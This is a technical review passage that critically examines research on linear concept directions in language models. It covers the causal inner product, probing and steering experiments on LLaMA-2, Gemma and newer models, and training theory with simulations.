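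Values near zero may also be easier to obtain than they look. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* points out that random vectors in a large whitened space are nearly orthogonal too. Noise in the estimated directions also pulls the values towards zero. Suppose a concept's difference vectors have an average cosine of 0.1 with each other, as in the rough calculation for the word-pair test. The mean of five such vectors, the number of pairs for "able"⇒"unable", then has a cosine of only about 0.60 with the true direction. The mean of six, the number for "accept"⇒"acceptable", has a cosine of about 0.63. If the true directions of those two concepts had a cosine of 0.5, and their noise were unrelated, the heatmap would show about 0.5 × 0.60 × 0.63, or 0.19. Noise therefore pushes the values towards the prediction here, whereas it made a positive result harder to get in the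 word-pair test.

The published heatmap shows the cosine for each pair only as a colour, on a scale labelled at steps of 0.2, so a reader can't distinguish a cosine of 0.02, which is typical of chance, from one of 0.08. Park and colleagues also didn't list all the pairs they regard as causally separable, so a reader can't compare the average for those pairs with the average for the rest.

They did run a further check on the assumption of uncorrelated scores. Using $\bar\lambda_W=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$, they computed the scores of all 32,000 tokens on male⇒female and English⇒French and found them uncorrelated. The scores for two verb concepts, "accept"⇒"accepts" and "add"⇒"adding", were correlated. But the covariance between two such sets of scores is

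$$\bar\gamma_W^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma_Z=\bar\gamma_W^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma_Z$$

which is the causal inner product again. For directions of length one, the correlation in the check is therefore the same number as the cosine behind the heatmap, up to its sign. The check illustrates two cells of the heatmap but adds no independent evidence for the assumption.

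### The ordinary inner product works on LLaMA-2 but not on Gemma

On LLaMA-2, the ordinary dot product does only a little worse than the causal inner product at making unrelated concepts orthogonal. Park and colleagues repeated the heatmap with ordinary cosines and were surprised to find that most separable concepts were still roughly orthogonal. But they judge the causal version clearly better, and name two concepts for which the difference is large.

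| Concept | Compared with | Ordinary cosine | Causal cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent⇒infrequent | Many separable concepts | High | Much lower |
| English⇒French | French⇒German, French⇒Spanish | Low | High |
| English⇒French | German⇒Spanish | Low | Near zero |

The theory predicts the first change. A possible explanation is that common and rare words lie far apart in the raw space. Word formation often turns a common word into a rarer one, as with "able" and "unable", so the directions of other concepts would include some of this frequency difference, which whitening would shrink.

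Whitening has the opposite effect on English⇒French, raising its cosine with two related concepts. This also has a plausible geometric explanation. About 90% of LLaMA-2's training text is English, and the average English word may lie far from the French, German and Spanish averages, which may be close to one another. English, French and German would then form a long, thin triangle, in which the step from English to French is almost perpendicular to the step from French to German. If English is five times as far from the other two as they are from each other, the cosine between these steps is 0.1 in absolute value. Whitening shrinks the directions along which the vocabulary varies most, which would make the triangle closer to equilateral and the cosine closer to 0.5. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

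Park and colleagues suggest that the ordinary inner product may work because the initial values of the weights, or some side effect of training, favour unembedding vectors that vary about equally in all directions. The covariance matrix would then be close to a multiple of the identity, and the two inner products would give nearly the same cosines. Jiang and colleagues instead use a simplified model in which training gives concepts raw alignment, which makes unrelated concepts orthogonal under the ordinary inner product. They caution that their conditions may not hold exactly in a real language model.

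On Gemma-2B, the heatmap for the causal inner product again has values near zero for separable concepts, but the ordinary inner product, according to Park and colleagues, "does not capture semantics". They suggest this may be because Gemma uses the same embedding table for input and output, which makes the origin of the unembedding space meaningful.

The position of the origin can't be the whole reason, however, because both heatmaps use differences between word vectors, which don't depend on the origin. A shared table might still matter if its use for input makes the vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. Gemma-2B also differs from LLaMA-2-7B in its training data, vocabulary and number of dimensions, so isolating the effect of the shared table would take a pair of models that differ in nothing else.

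The Gemma-2B result is also evidence against raw alignment in that model. When two concepts are separable, the context direction for one leaves the other unchanged, so its dot product with the other's word direction is zero in any coordinates. If raw alignment held, that context direction would be parallel to its own concept's word direction, so the two word directions would be orthogonal under the ordinary dot product. On Gemma-2B they often are not. On LLaMA-2, the heatmap for the ordinary dot product is compatible with both hypotheses.

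The success on Gemma-2B shows that whitening helps, but it doesn't show that the benefit depends on the particular directions in the covariance matrix. In a later test on 17 models, Acharya and colleagues found that matrices with randomly chosen directions worked just as well for transferring concepts from one language to another.

### Are languages separable from one another?

Languages are a harder test than gender or capitalisation because they share words, spelling and history. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the causal inner product to three newer models, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B. They used four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). They tested 31 concepts, consisting of the 28 pairs of these languages and three concepts unrelated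 to language, including male⇒female.

The word pairs came from a bilingual lexicon for English, German, French and Spanish, and from Google Translate for the other four languages. As in the LLaMA-2 study, Marinov and colleagues kept only words that the model stores as a single token. They first repeated the leave-one-out projection test. In Qwen3-4B, the model they discuss in most detail, male⇒female separated cleanly from random word pairs, while most language pairs separated only partly. Closely related or poorly represented languages gave the weakest results. Dutch–Swedish, for example, was better than random but clearly weaker than English–French.

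In the heatmap, most language pairs with no language in common are nearly orthogonal. The 28 language pairs form 378 combinations, and in 168 of them the two pairs share a language, as English–French and French–German do. As with the four languages in LLaMA-2, we would expect a cosine of around 0.5 for those combinations even if the eight languages were equally far apart, so the other 210 are the useful ones for judging how similar particular languages are.

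Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening in many dimensions can by itself produce near-orthogonality. They therefore put more weight on the exceptions, which they say follow known relationships between languages. For example, the directions for German overlap with capitalisation, as the translation concepts did in LLaMA-2. This reading is sensible, because chance alone would not make the large values fall on related languages. But the study shows the pattern only in a heatmap. Correlating the cosines with an independent measure of linguistic distance would have been a stronger test.

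Tests on passages of text gave clearer evidence that languages are not fully separable. Marinov and colleagues projected Qwen3-4B's context embeddings of random French and Spanish Wikipedia passages onto the word directions. Directions involving French or Spanish separated the two sets of passages well. Male⇒female and German⇒English left them largely overlapping, as one would expect of unrelated concepts. But Italian⇒Portuguese also separated them to some extent, although it involves neither language. If the two contrasts were causally separable, changing a text from French to Spanish should not move it along the Italian⇒Portuguese direction. The passages were not translations of each other, however, so differences in subject matter could contribute. Spanish and Portuguese were also harder to separate from each other than less similar languages.

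Shared spelling probably contributes to these exceptions. Park and colleagues assume that the value of each concept can be read from the output word, so "king" is definitely English and "roi" definitely French. But "casa" means "house" in Spanish, Portuguese and Italian, and "hand" is the same word in English, Dutch and Swedish. A model that stores such a word as one token has the same vector for it in every language. The more words two languages share, the fewer pairs are left to estimate the direction between them, and the less sense it makes to treat the choice of language as a property of the next word.

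Marinov and colleagues also plotted the languages of each family as points in the whitened space. The four Germanic languages form a tetrahedron, as any four points that don't lie in a plane do, and it is roughly orthogonal to a direction for the Germanic family as a whole. More similar languages lie closer together, which is further evidence that the model represents related languages similarly. All eight languages are Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet, so the study doesn't test whether languages with different scripts, such as Russian and Chinese, would be easier to separate.

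## From words to contexts: reading and steering LLaMA-2 with word directions

The word-pair test and the heatmaps use only LLaMA-2's unembedding table, so they require no text. If the word directions matter for what the model does, they should also be connected to the vectors it computes from real passages. Park and colleagues proved two theorems about this connection and tested both. The first is that a word direction can measure a concept in a context. The second is that a transformed version of the same direction can change that concept in the model's output without changing unrelated concepts.

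### Measurement and intervention

Both theorems follow quickly from the softmax. The log-odds of one word over another are the dot product of the context embedding with the difference between the two word vectors. If a concept $W$ has an exact direction $\bar\gamma_W$, the difference for each counterfactual pair $i$ is $a_i\bar\gamma_W$ for some positive number $a_i$, so

$$\log\frac{P(y_i(1)\mid x)}{P(y_i(0)\mid x)}=a_i\,\lambda(x)\cdot\bar\gamma_W$$

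The number $a_i$ may differ between "king"/"queen" and "roi"/"reine", but the direction is the same for both. Projecting a context embedding on $\bar\gamma_W$ therefore works as a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that detects a concept from a model's internal vectors. Researchers normally train a probe on labelled contexts, and it can pick up accidental correlations. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe trained to detect French might partly detect texts about men. A direction estimated from word pairs can't pick up this correlation from the texts, and Park and colleagues suggest regarding it as an ideal probe.

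The intervention theorem is about steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal state to change its output. Adding $\alpha$ times the context direction $\bar\lambda_W$ to a context embedding changes the log-odds between two words by $\alpha$ times the dot product of $\bar\lambda_W$ with the difference between the words' vectors. The two conditions on $\bar\lambda_W$ make this dot product positive for the concept's own word pairs and zero for the pairs of any causally separable concept. Steering towards "female" should therefore raise the odds of "queen" over "king" but not change the odds of "King" over "king".

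Testing this requires $\bar\lambda_W$. Park and colleagues found it difficult to write pairs of contexts that differ in only one concept, so they computed the vector from the word direction using the inverse covariance matrix. The steering test therefore shows what this computed vector does, but not whether real contexts that differ in gender are separated along it.

### Reading the language of Wikipedia passages

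For the measurement test, Park and colleagues took word pairs from word2word, a public bilingual lexicon. They kept pairs, such as "musique" and "música", whose words are each other's top translation and are single tokens in LLaMA-2. They then sampled Wikipedia passages of random length, each ending just before one of these words. This gave 218 French and 214 Spanish passages, and between 205 and 278 passages per language for three other language pairs. The passages are not translations of each other.

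The French passages fall on the negative side when projected onto the French⇒Spanish word direction, and the Spanish passages fall on the positive side, as the theorem predicts. The two sets overlap when projected onto the male⇒female direction, and Park and colleagues conclude that this direction does not predict a passage's language. They give histograms but no accuracy figure.

They also projected the same passages on all 27 directions, again without scores, but the labelled axes indicate how widely the projections spread. French⇒Spanish has the widest axis, from −0.4 to 0.4. French⇒German extends further on the negative side and German⇒Spanish further on the positive side, as we would expect if French passages score low on the first and Spanish passages score high on the second. The capitalisation axis is just as wide as these two, but passages in either language that call for a capital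 letter next would also produce a wide spread, so width alone does not show that a direction separates the languages.

### A projection is an average of log-odds

The probing test uses real contexts, so it could have failed. But it is easier to pass than it looks. Park and colleagues estimate the concept direction as the mean of the difference vectors, up to its length. The dot product of a context embedding with that mean is

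$$\lambda(x)\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\gamma(y_i(1))-\gamma(y_i(0))\big]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(y_i(1)\mid x)}{P(y_i(0)\mid x)}$$

This holds exactly, even if the differences are far from parallel. The projection on French⇒Spanish is the log-odds of the Spanish word over its French translation, averaged across 35 word pairs and divided by a constant. If the pairs have an average projection of 10 on the concept direction, a reading of 0.4 corresponds to average log-odds of 4, so the model favours the Spanish words by about 55 to 1.

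Any model that assigns higher probability to French words after French text and to Spanish words after Spanish text will pass this test. Even if the 35 differences were all at right angles to one another, so that the concept had no direction, the average log-odds would still be negative in French passages and positive in Spanish ones, and the histograms would still separate. The overlap on male⇒female is also unsurprising, because there is little reason for "actress" to be more likely relative to "actor" in Spanish articles than in French ones.

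The identity may also explain why Marinov and colleagues found that Italian⇒Portuguese partly separated French from Spanish passages in Qwen3-4B. If some Portuguese words in the list are also Spanish words, a Spanish passage makes them more likely, which raises the average.

The test shows that a direction computed from a few dozen word pairs, with no labelled passages, can be used to distinguish French text from Spanish, which is useful in practice. Testing the theorem's stronger claim, that one direction works for every pair, would require checking whether the log-odds of the individual pairs rise and fall together from passage to passage.

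### Steering from "king" to "queen"

For the intervention test, Park and colleagues chose four words that differ in gender and capitalisation: "king", "queen", "King" and "Queen". They had GPT-4 write sentence openings that "king" should complete, and kept the 15 for which LLaMA-2 ranked "king" first. These included "Long live the", "The lion is the" and "A male sovereign who reigns over a kingdom is a".

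For each of the 27 concepts $C$, Park and colleagues added $\alpha\bar\lambda_C$ to each context embedding, with $\alpha$ rising from 0 to 0.4. Their plots show each context as an arrow whose horizontal movement is the change in the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and whose vertical movement is the change in the log-odds of "King" over "king". Steering along male⇒female raises the first but not the second. Steering along lower⇒upper should do the reverse, and steering along French⇒Spanish should change neither. They report that the results confirm these expectations.

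They also published the five most likely next words for three of the contexts. The table gives the top word at each strength.

| Context | $\alpha=0$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Long live the" | king | Queen | queen | queen | queen |
| "The prince matured and eventually became the" | king | king | em | queen | queen |
| "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a" | king | king | her | woman | woman |

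In the first context, "king" drops to fifth place at 0.2 and out of the top five at 0.3, when the top five are "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". In the third context, "queen" never ranks above second, although the top three at 0.4 are "woman", "queen" and "female".

### The arrows do not depend on the context

The log-odds plots contain less information than fifteen contexts and 27 directions suggest. After steering, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are

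$$\big(\lambda(x)+\alpha\bar\lambda_C\big)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

Subtracting the log-odds before steering removes $\lambda(x)$. Since $\bar\lambda_C=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_C$, the change is

$$\alpha\,\bar\gamma_C^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)=\alpha\,\langle\bar\gamma_C,\ \gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\rangle_C$$

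The formula no longer includes the context, so all fifteen arrows for a given concept have the same length and direction and differ only in where they start. Each concept contributes two numbers, one for each axis, so the plots for all 27 concepts contain 54. One could compute all of them from the unembedding table without running the model. The log-odds also change linearly with $\alpha$ by construction.

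*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a similar result for steering in general, where the added term again doesn't depend on the vector being steered. That derivation has to assume that concept vectors are nearly orthogonal and that the model reads each concept along its own vector, while the derivation for the last layer needs only the softmax.

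The flat off-target lines are therefore the orthogonality result again, for one more word pair. When we steer along male⇒female, the log-odds of "King" over "king" change by $\alpha$ times the causal inner product of male⇒female with a single capitalisation difference. The heatmap already showed that product for the average capitalisation difference. Chance alone would also produce flat lines. The projections of random word pairs on a concept direction should have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so steering at $\alpha = 0.4$ would typically change the log-odds of two unrelated words by about 0.6, which is hard to see on an axis labelled from −10 to 10.

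Steering raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 0.4 times the projection of that pair's difference on the male⇒female direction, the same quantity used in the word-pair test. But here Park and colleagues used the mean of all eleven pairs, without leaving one out, and "king"/"queen" is very probably one of them. If so, the arrow would point right even if the pairs had nothing in common. As in the word-pair test without the leave-one-out step, each of eleven unrelated differences would have a cosine of 0.30 with their mean. With a typical whitened length of 90, the log-odds would rise by 0.4 × 0.30 × 90, or about 11. With half that length, which may be more realistic for two related words, they would still rise by about 5. Steering with a direction estimated from the other ten pairs would remove this problem.

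The plots also aren't evidence for whitened alignment over raw alignment. If we steered with the word direction, without the covariance matrix, the same derivation would give the ordinary dot product instead of the causal one. Most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 are roughly orthogonal under the ordinary dot product too, so most of the off-target lines should again be nearly flat. Park and colleagues don't report this comparison.

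### What the top-ranked words add

The lists of top words do depend on the contexts, though only through the probabilities before steering. The steered probability of any token $y$ is

$$P_\alpha(y\mid x)\;\propto\;P(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\alpha\,\bar\lambda_W\cdot\gamma(y)\big)$$

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives the same kind of exponential factor in a simplified model of steering. Each token's factor is the same in every context, so steering at the last layer amounts to multiplying each of the 32,000 token probabilities by a fixed weight and rescaling the results to sum to one. After steering, "queen" is more likely than "woman" following "Long live the" but less likely following "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a" because the two words' initial probabilities differ between these contexts.

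Steering could have failed in a way that the log-odds plots would not show, because they involve only three of the 32,000 tokens. A word fragment or a rare foreign word might have had a larger weight than "queen" and become the most likely next word. In the three published contexts, the words that come up are mostly female ones that fit the sentence, which is evidence that the steering vector captures gender across much of the vocabulary. However, words such as "woman" and "wife" are probably also among the eleven pairs, which weakens this evidence.

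Some details in the lists fit the theory less well. Park and colleagues count "her" among the words that reflect the female direction after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a". But "her" already ranks fourth before any steering, even though a pronoun makes no sense after "a". It is probably the beginning of "hereditary", and steering promotes it because the fragment and the pronoun share one vector. At a steering strength of 0.2, it is the model's top choice, so the model would probably continue with "hereditary", which doesn't indicate the ruler's sex.

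After "Long live the", capitalisation also changes. "Queen" ranks above "queen" at strengths 0 and 0.1 and below it from 0.2 onwards, although under the intervention theorem, steering for gender should leave the odds between the two constant. The change could be small if the two words were almost tied. The published plots would not show it because they track capitalisation only for "king". The estimate of the direction may again be the cause, since it would favour "queen" if that token was one of the words averaged.

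### Constant log-odds and changing probabilities

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues later criticised their own way of testing steering because "logit differences are not probabilities". The log-odds between two words can stay constant while both words become more or less probable, because the probabilities of all tokens sum to one.

In the context "He is my", a model might give "father" 90%, "mother" 1% and "friend" 9%. Steering towards "female" multiplies the weight of "mother" by some factor, divides that of "father" by the same factor and leaves that of "friend" unchanged. When the factor is 9, the weights of "father", "mother" and "friend" are 0.10, 0.09 and 0.09, so the probability of "friend" rises to 32%. When the factor is 100, "mother" has 91% and "friend" falls back to 8%. At intermediate steering strengths, a word unrelated to the concept gains probability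 because "father" has already fallen and "mother" has not yet risen enough to replace it.

The same thing seems to happen in LLaMA-2 after "The prince matured and eventually became the". The fragment "em", which could begin "emperor" or "empress", starts in second place. At 0.2 it ranks first, with "king" fourth and "queen" fifth. At 0.3 "queen" overtakes "em".

Park and colleagues measured this leakage in Gemma-3-4B. In one example, they steered from base verbs to third-person forms, using a sentence about what it costs US taxpayers to build something, cut off just before a second verb. Ideally, probability would move from "maintain" to "maintains" and from "operate" to "operates". With plain vector addition, a large share went to unrelated words such as "to" partway through the steering.

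Their remedy, dual steering, looks for the context vector that gives a probe the desired reading while changing the model's predictions as little as possible. In practice it takes many small steps, each of which multiplies the probe direction by the inverse of the context-dependent covariance matrix from the previous section, slightly adjusted so that the inverse exists. The LLaMA-2 method multiplies the word direction by the inverse of the fixed matrix instead, so it is a version of dual steering that ignores the context.

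In tests on several concepts, including English⇒French, dual steering preserved unrelated predictions better than plain addition did. Plain addition worked best with a direction computed from the average difference between real contexts. With that direction, the total probability of the concept's word pairs often stayed nearly constant, but the ranking of unrelated words could still change considerably.

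### Controls, longer texts and earlier layers

The LLaMA-2 test also has no random control. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) includes one in its experiments on steering a model from one language to another, using random vectors of the same length as the steering vector to check that an effect comes from the direction and not just from the size of the disturbance. For LLaMA-2, we can calculate the control's effect on the log-odds in advance. A random direction of the same whitened length would typically change the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by about 0.6 at strength 0.4. For the top-ranked words, a control would show how often a random disturbance of that size displaces "king".

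Park and colleagues looked only at the next token. When Marinov and colleagues applied the same kind of steering to Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B, with strengths up to 1, the log-odds again shifted in the expected direction, by amounts that varied between language pairs. But the vectors gave only limited control over the text the models then generated, and the results depended heavily on the context and on how the tokenizer split the words. The derivation makes this less surprising, because a shift in log-odds at the last layer follows from the word vectors and does not require the model to continue writing in the new language.

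Researchers who want to change a model's behaviour usually steer its intermediate layers instead. The remaining layers then process the added vector together with the context, so its effect is no longer a fixed set of weights on the vocabulary. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) shows this difference in Llama-3.1-8B, using steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning. Vectors added at most of the earlier layers shifted the final state in similar directions, whereas a vector added at the last layer shifted it in a clearly different direction.

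## Why training may align the two spaces: theory and a simulated model

For the steering test, Park, Choe and Veitch had to use the inverse covariance matrix to compute a context direction from a word direction. This step would be unnecessary under raw alignment, but good predictions alone can't guarantee raw alignment. If the two directions coincide, something else about training must be responsible. Jiang and colleagues propose what that might be, using a simplified model of language, and test their theory in simulations.

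### Words and contexts as lists of concepts

The simplified model describes language with $m$ binary concepts, such as royalty (royal or not) and gender (female or male). Every token has a value for every concept, and no two tokens have the same list of values. A context fixes the values of some concepts and leaves the rest unknown. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender unknown. A token that contradicts a known value has probability zero. The probability of any other token is the probability of its values for the unknown concepts, given the known values.

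With $m$ binary concepts, a complete data set has $2^m$ tokens and $3^m$ contexts, since each concept in a context can be 0, 1 or unknown. Seven concepts give 128 tokens and 2,187 contexts. The concepts may be correlated.

The simulated model learns these probabilities through a softmax over dot products, the same kind of output layer that LLaMA-2 uses. But its context embeddings are vectors in a lookup table, which training can move independently, whereas a real language model computes them with a network whose weights are shared across contexts.

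### Linear structure from matching odds

The first route to linear structure resembles older explanations of word analogies. Let $\Delta_j$ be the difference between the two word vectors in pair $j$, such as $\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})$. Suppose that in every context $x$ that leaves gender open, the log-odds of female over male are the same number $a$ for every pair. By the softmax formula,

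$$\lambda(x)\cdot\Delta_j=a\qquad\text{for every pair } j$$

The difference between any two of the $\Delta_j$ is therefore orthogonal to all these contexts. So all the $\Delta_j$ have the same projection onto the space the contexts span, and the concept has a single direction there.

The condition holds if the concepts are independent and the model has learned the correct probabilities. Jiang and colleagues call it stringent. If the odds for one concept depend on $n$ others, their proof gives a subspace of at most $2^n$ dimensions instead of a single direction, so three such concepts could mean up to eight dimensions.

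The result also doesn't cover the part of each difference that lies outside the space spanned by those contexts, and this part can be the whole difference. If male and female are equally likely, for example, $a$ is zero, and so is the component that the proof covers. Any difference between "king" and "queen" then lies entirely outside that space and can be detected only with contexts where the gender is known.

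### Linear structure from gradient descent

The second route starts with those remaining contexts. If a context fixes the gender as male, the correct probability of "queen" is zero. A softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps lowering the log-odds of "queen" over "king".

To study this pressure, Jiang and colleagues isolate a small part of the training problem. They take one context $\lambda_1$ that fixes only "female" and another, $\lambda_0$, that fixes only "male", and minimise

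$$L=\sum_j\left[e^{-\lambda_1\cdot\Delta_j}+e^{\lambda_0\cdot\Delta_j}\right]$$

The loss is small when every word difference has a large positive dot product with the female context and a large negative one with the male context. Many directions achieve this, and the loss can approach zero along any of them.

Suppose first that the two contexts stay fixed and gradient descent adjusts only the words. Each $\Delta_j$ then acts as a linear classifier that must separate the same two contexts. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on such a problem converges to the maximum-margin direction, the one that separates the examples by the widest gap. The problem is the same for every word pair, so all the differences end up parallel, regardless of the odds of male and female in the data.

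This gives the words a shared direction but doesn't guarantee raw alignment. For example, if $\lambda_1=(1,0)$ and $\lambda_0=(0,2)$, the maximum-margin direction is (1, −0.5) and the context difference is (1, −2), so their cosine is 0.80.

The main theorem covers training words and contexts together. If all the vectors start at right angles to each other, and the word differences start with equal lengths, as do the contexts, then the word differences become parallel to each other and to $\lambda_1-\lambda_0$. The theorem guarantees this raw alignment only in the limit of infinitely many steps.

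### Two vectors trained together

The alignment is easiest to see with only one word difference $u$ and one context difference $v$, and the loss $L=e^{-u\cdot v}$. A step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives

$$u\leftarrow u+\eta L\,v\qquad\qquad v\leftarrow v+\eta L\,u$$

Each vector moves in the direction of the other. With $\eta=0.5$ and vectors that start at right angles, the first steps are:

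| Step | $u$ | $v$ | Loss | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| 2 | (1.09, 0.68) | (0.68, 1.09) | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 3 | (1.17, 0.81) | (0.81, 1.17) | 0.15 | 0.93 |

Each step multiplies the sum $u+v$ by $1+\eta L$ and the difference $u-v$ by $1-\eta L$. The sum grows and the difference shrinks, so both vectors approach half the sum. Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine between the vectors rises towards 1 if the step size is below one divided by the starting loss and the vectors don't start in exactly opposite directions.

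The loss doesn't require this alignment. The vectors (1, 0) and (1.89, 10) have the same loss as those in the last row, but their cosine is only 0.19. Gradient descent doesn't reach them from this start because it changes $v$ only along $u$, so it never adds a component to $v$ that doesn't reduce the loss. Mathematicians call this tendency to reach some equally good solutions rather than others the implicit bias of the optimiser.

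This also explains how training can favour the coordinates in which the computer stores the vectors, even though the predictions do not depend on the choice of coordinates. Replacing $u$ by $Au$ and $v$ by $A^{-\top}v$ leaves the loss unchanged but changes the path of gradient descent. The step for the first vector becomes $\eta L A^{-\top}v$, whereas transforming the original step into the new coordinates gives $\eta LAv$. These agree for every $v$ only if $A$ is a rotation or reflection, which preserves all cosines.

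How far the alignment gets depends on the starting lengths. If $u$ and $v$ start at right angles with length $r$ and the steps are very small, the equations can be solved exactly, and

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\sqrt{(u\cdot v)^2+r^4}}$$

When the dot product reaches 7 (odds of about 1,100 to 1), the cosine is 0.99 for vectors that started with length 1 but only 0.61 for vectors that started with length 3. A model trained for a finite time may therefore be only partly aligned, even if the rest of the theory is right.

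The optimiser's implicit bias matters much more for raw alignment than for linear encoding. Marconato and colleagues proved that exact linear encoding depends only on a model's predictions, so the optimiser can produce it only by influencing those predictions, for instance by determining how close to zero the near-zero probabilities are. Raw alignment can differ even between two models with identical predictions.

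### Simulations with complete and incomplete data

The theorem covers only part of the loss, so Jiang and colleagues also trained small models on the whole prediction task. They generated random dependencies among the concepts, drew lists of concept values, hid some of them, and trained the lookup tables to predict the full list. The vectors had as many dimensions as there were concepts. The results table gives average cosines between difference vectors for the same concept.

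| Training data and optimiser | Concepts | Among words | Among contexts | Between words and contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, stochastic gradient descent | 3–7 | 0.972–0.997 | 0.971–0.985 | 0.973–0.990 |
| Complete, Adam | 3–7 | 0.910–0.996 | 0.918–0.977 | 0.926–0.983 |
| Contexts missing, up to 50 patterns of hidden values | 10 | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| Contexts missing, up to 100 patterns | 10 | 0.957 | 0.915 | 0.934 |
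| Contexts and concept combinations missing | 10 | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| Contexts and concept combinations missing | 12 | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

With complete data, both spaces have almost exactly linear structure and the two directions almost coincide. This supports extending the argument from the fragment to the full loss, at least for models of this kind. Leaving out contexts makes little difference. Ten concepts give 1,024 possible patterns of hidden values, and 50 of them were enough for a cosine of 0.959.

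Leaving out combinations of concepts has a much larger effect. The word differences remain nearly parallel, but the context differences are much less parallel, and the cosine between the two spaces falls to 0.855 with ten concepts and 0.696 with twelve.

This setting is the closest of these to real language. Fifteen binary concepts have 32,768 combinations, more than LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens, and 27 independent concepts would have more than 134 million. Most combinations have no token, and many make no sense, such as a female past-tense form of "table".

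A small example suggests why the contexts are affected most. Suppose the vocabulary contains "king", "queen" and "man" but has no word for a woman who isn't royal. A context that fixes "female" then leaves only "queen", so it also implies royalty, while a context that fixes "male" does not. The difference between the two contexts therefore mixes gender with royalty, even though "king" and "queen" still differ only in gender.

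Jiang and colleagues similarly suggest that missing combinations may disturb the alignment by creating more zero probabilities. They also suggest that these models may have needed more training, because the number of contexts grows from 59,049 with ten concepts to 531,441 with twelve. Training the same models for longer would help distinguish between the two explanations. Even the cosine of 0.696 is far higher than those they measured in LLaMA-2.

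The simulations also produced nearly orthogonal directions for different concepts, whether or not the concepts were correlated. In the theory, orthogonality follows from raw alignment only for unrelated concepts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that vector length explains the difference. Near-zero probabilities require very large dot products within a concept, so the vectors become long. The dot products between different concepts stay moderate, so dividing them by those lengths gives small cosines. If they are right, near-orthogonal directions in a trained model are weak evidence that the concepts are independent.

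### Where real models break the assumptions

Real vocabularies also violate the one-token-per-combination rule because different tokens can have nearly the same meaning, as "big" and "large" do, and a single fragment such as "est" can have several uses.

The theorem covers only the part of the loss that comes from contexts fixing a single concept. The full loss includes many other contexts, which move the same word vectors in different directions. In an example with three concepts, a model that learns only from contexts fixing the first or the second can end up with a direction for the second concept that depends on the value of the first. Separating the two requires more varied contexts. The simulations show that training on such contexts can give good results in a small model, but they treat each context as a free vector, so they don't test what happens when a network must compute all its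 context embeddings with the same weights.

The requirement that the vectors start at right angles is less of a problem. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal, and the simulations worked without this requirement.

The effect of the optimiser is harder to assess. Meta trained LLaMA-2 with AdamW, a variant of Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. These steps depend on the coordinate axes, so the rotation argument above no longer applies. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an earlier proof gave Adam the same kind of margin preference as gradient descent, but only when a small constant in Adam's formula eventually dominates and makes it behave like gradient descent. *Watch Your Step* (2026) describes a preference for a margin based on a different measure of length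 in sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. It also finds that Adam's own preference depends on how the step size changes during training.

A different margin doesn't necessarily prevent alignment. In the two-vector problem, sign descent also brings the vectors together, though towards a diagonal of the coordinate system instead of their original sum. The simulations with Adam are more direct evidence, since the cosines between the two spaces stay above 0.92.

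*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) shows that an optimiser can shape geometry that the loss doesn't determine. Under stochastic gradient descent, the changes to all the unembedding vectors in a step sum to zero, so their average stays fixed. Under Adam the changes don't have to sum to zero, so the whole vocabulary can drift in one direction. This drift cancels when one word's vector is subtracted from another's, so it doesn't affect concept directions. But it does mean that results for gradient descent don't automatically apply to a model trained with Adam.

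Given these gaps, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on large language models, overstates the argument by reporting that it shows training "naturally compels the formation of these linear representations". The theorems show that one part of training pushes concept directions towards being linear and aligned. Whether this effect prevails in a full-sized model has to be tested empirically.

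### Linear contexts without raw alignment

Later work removes the least realistic assumption but loses the alignment result. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, allow several combinations of concepts to produce the same token, and allow a text to leave some concepts undetermined. They assume that the model predicts correctly and make no use of the optimiser. Their theorem states that the context embedding is approximately

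$$\lambda(x)\approx A\,\big[\log P(c\mid x)\big]_c+b$$

where $c$ runs over all combinations of concept values. In words, the embedding is a linear function of how probable each combination is, given the text. If two contexts differ only in gender, the difference between their embeddings then lies along a direction that $A$ determines.

The approximation also requires a strong condition. LLaMA-2-7B would need 4,097 tokens whose vectors are sufficiently varied but which all give nearly the same probabilities for the underlying concepts. Liu and colleagues defend this condition by arguing that each token reflects only a few concepts, but the condition fits poorly with words such as "king" and "queen", which indicate different genders.

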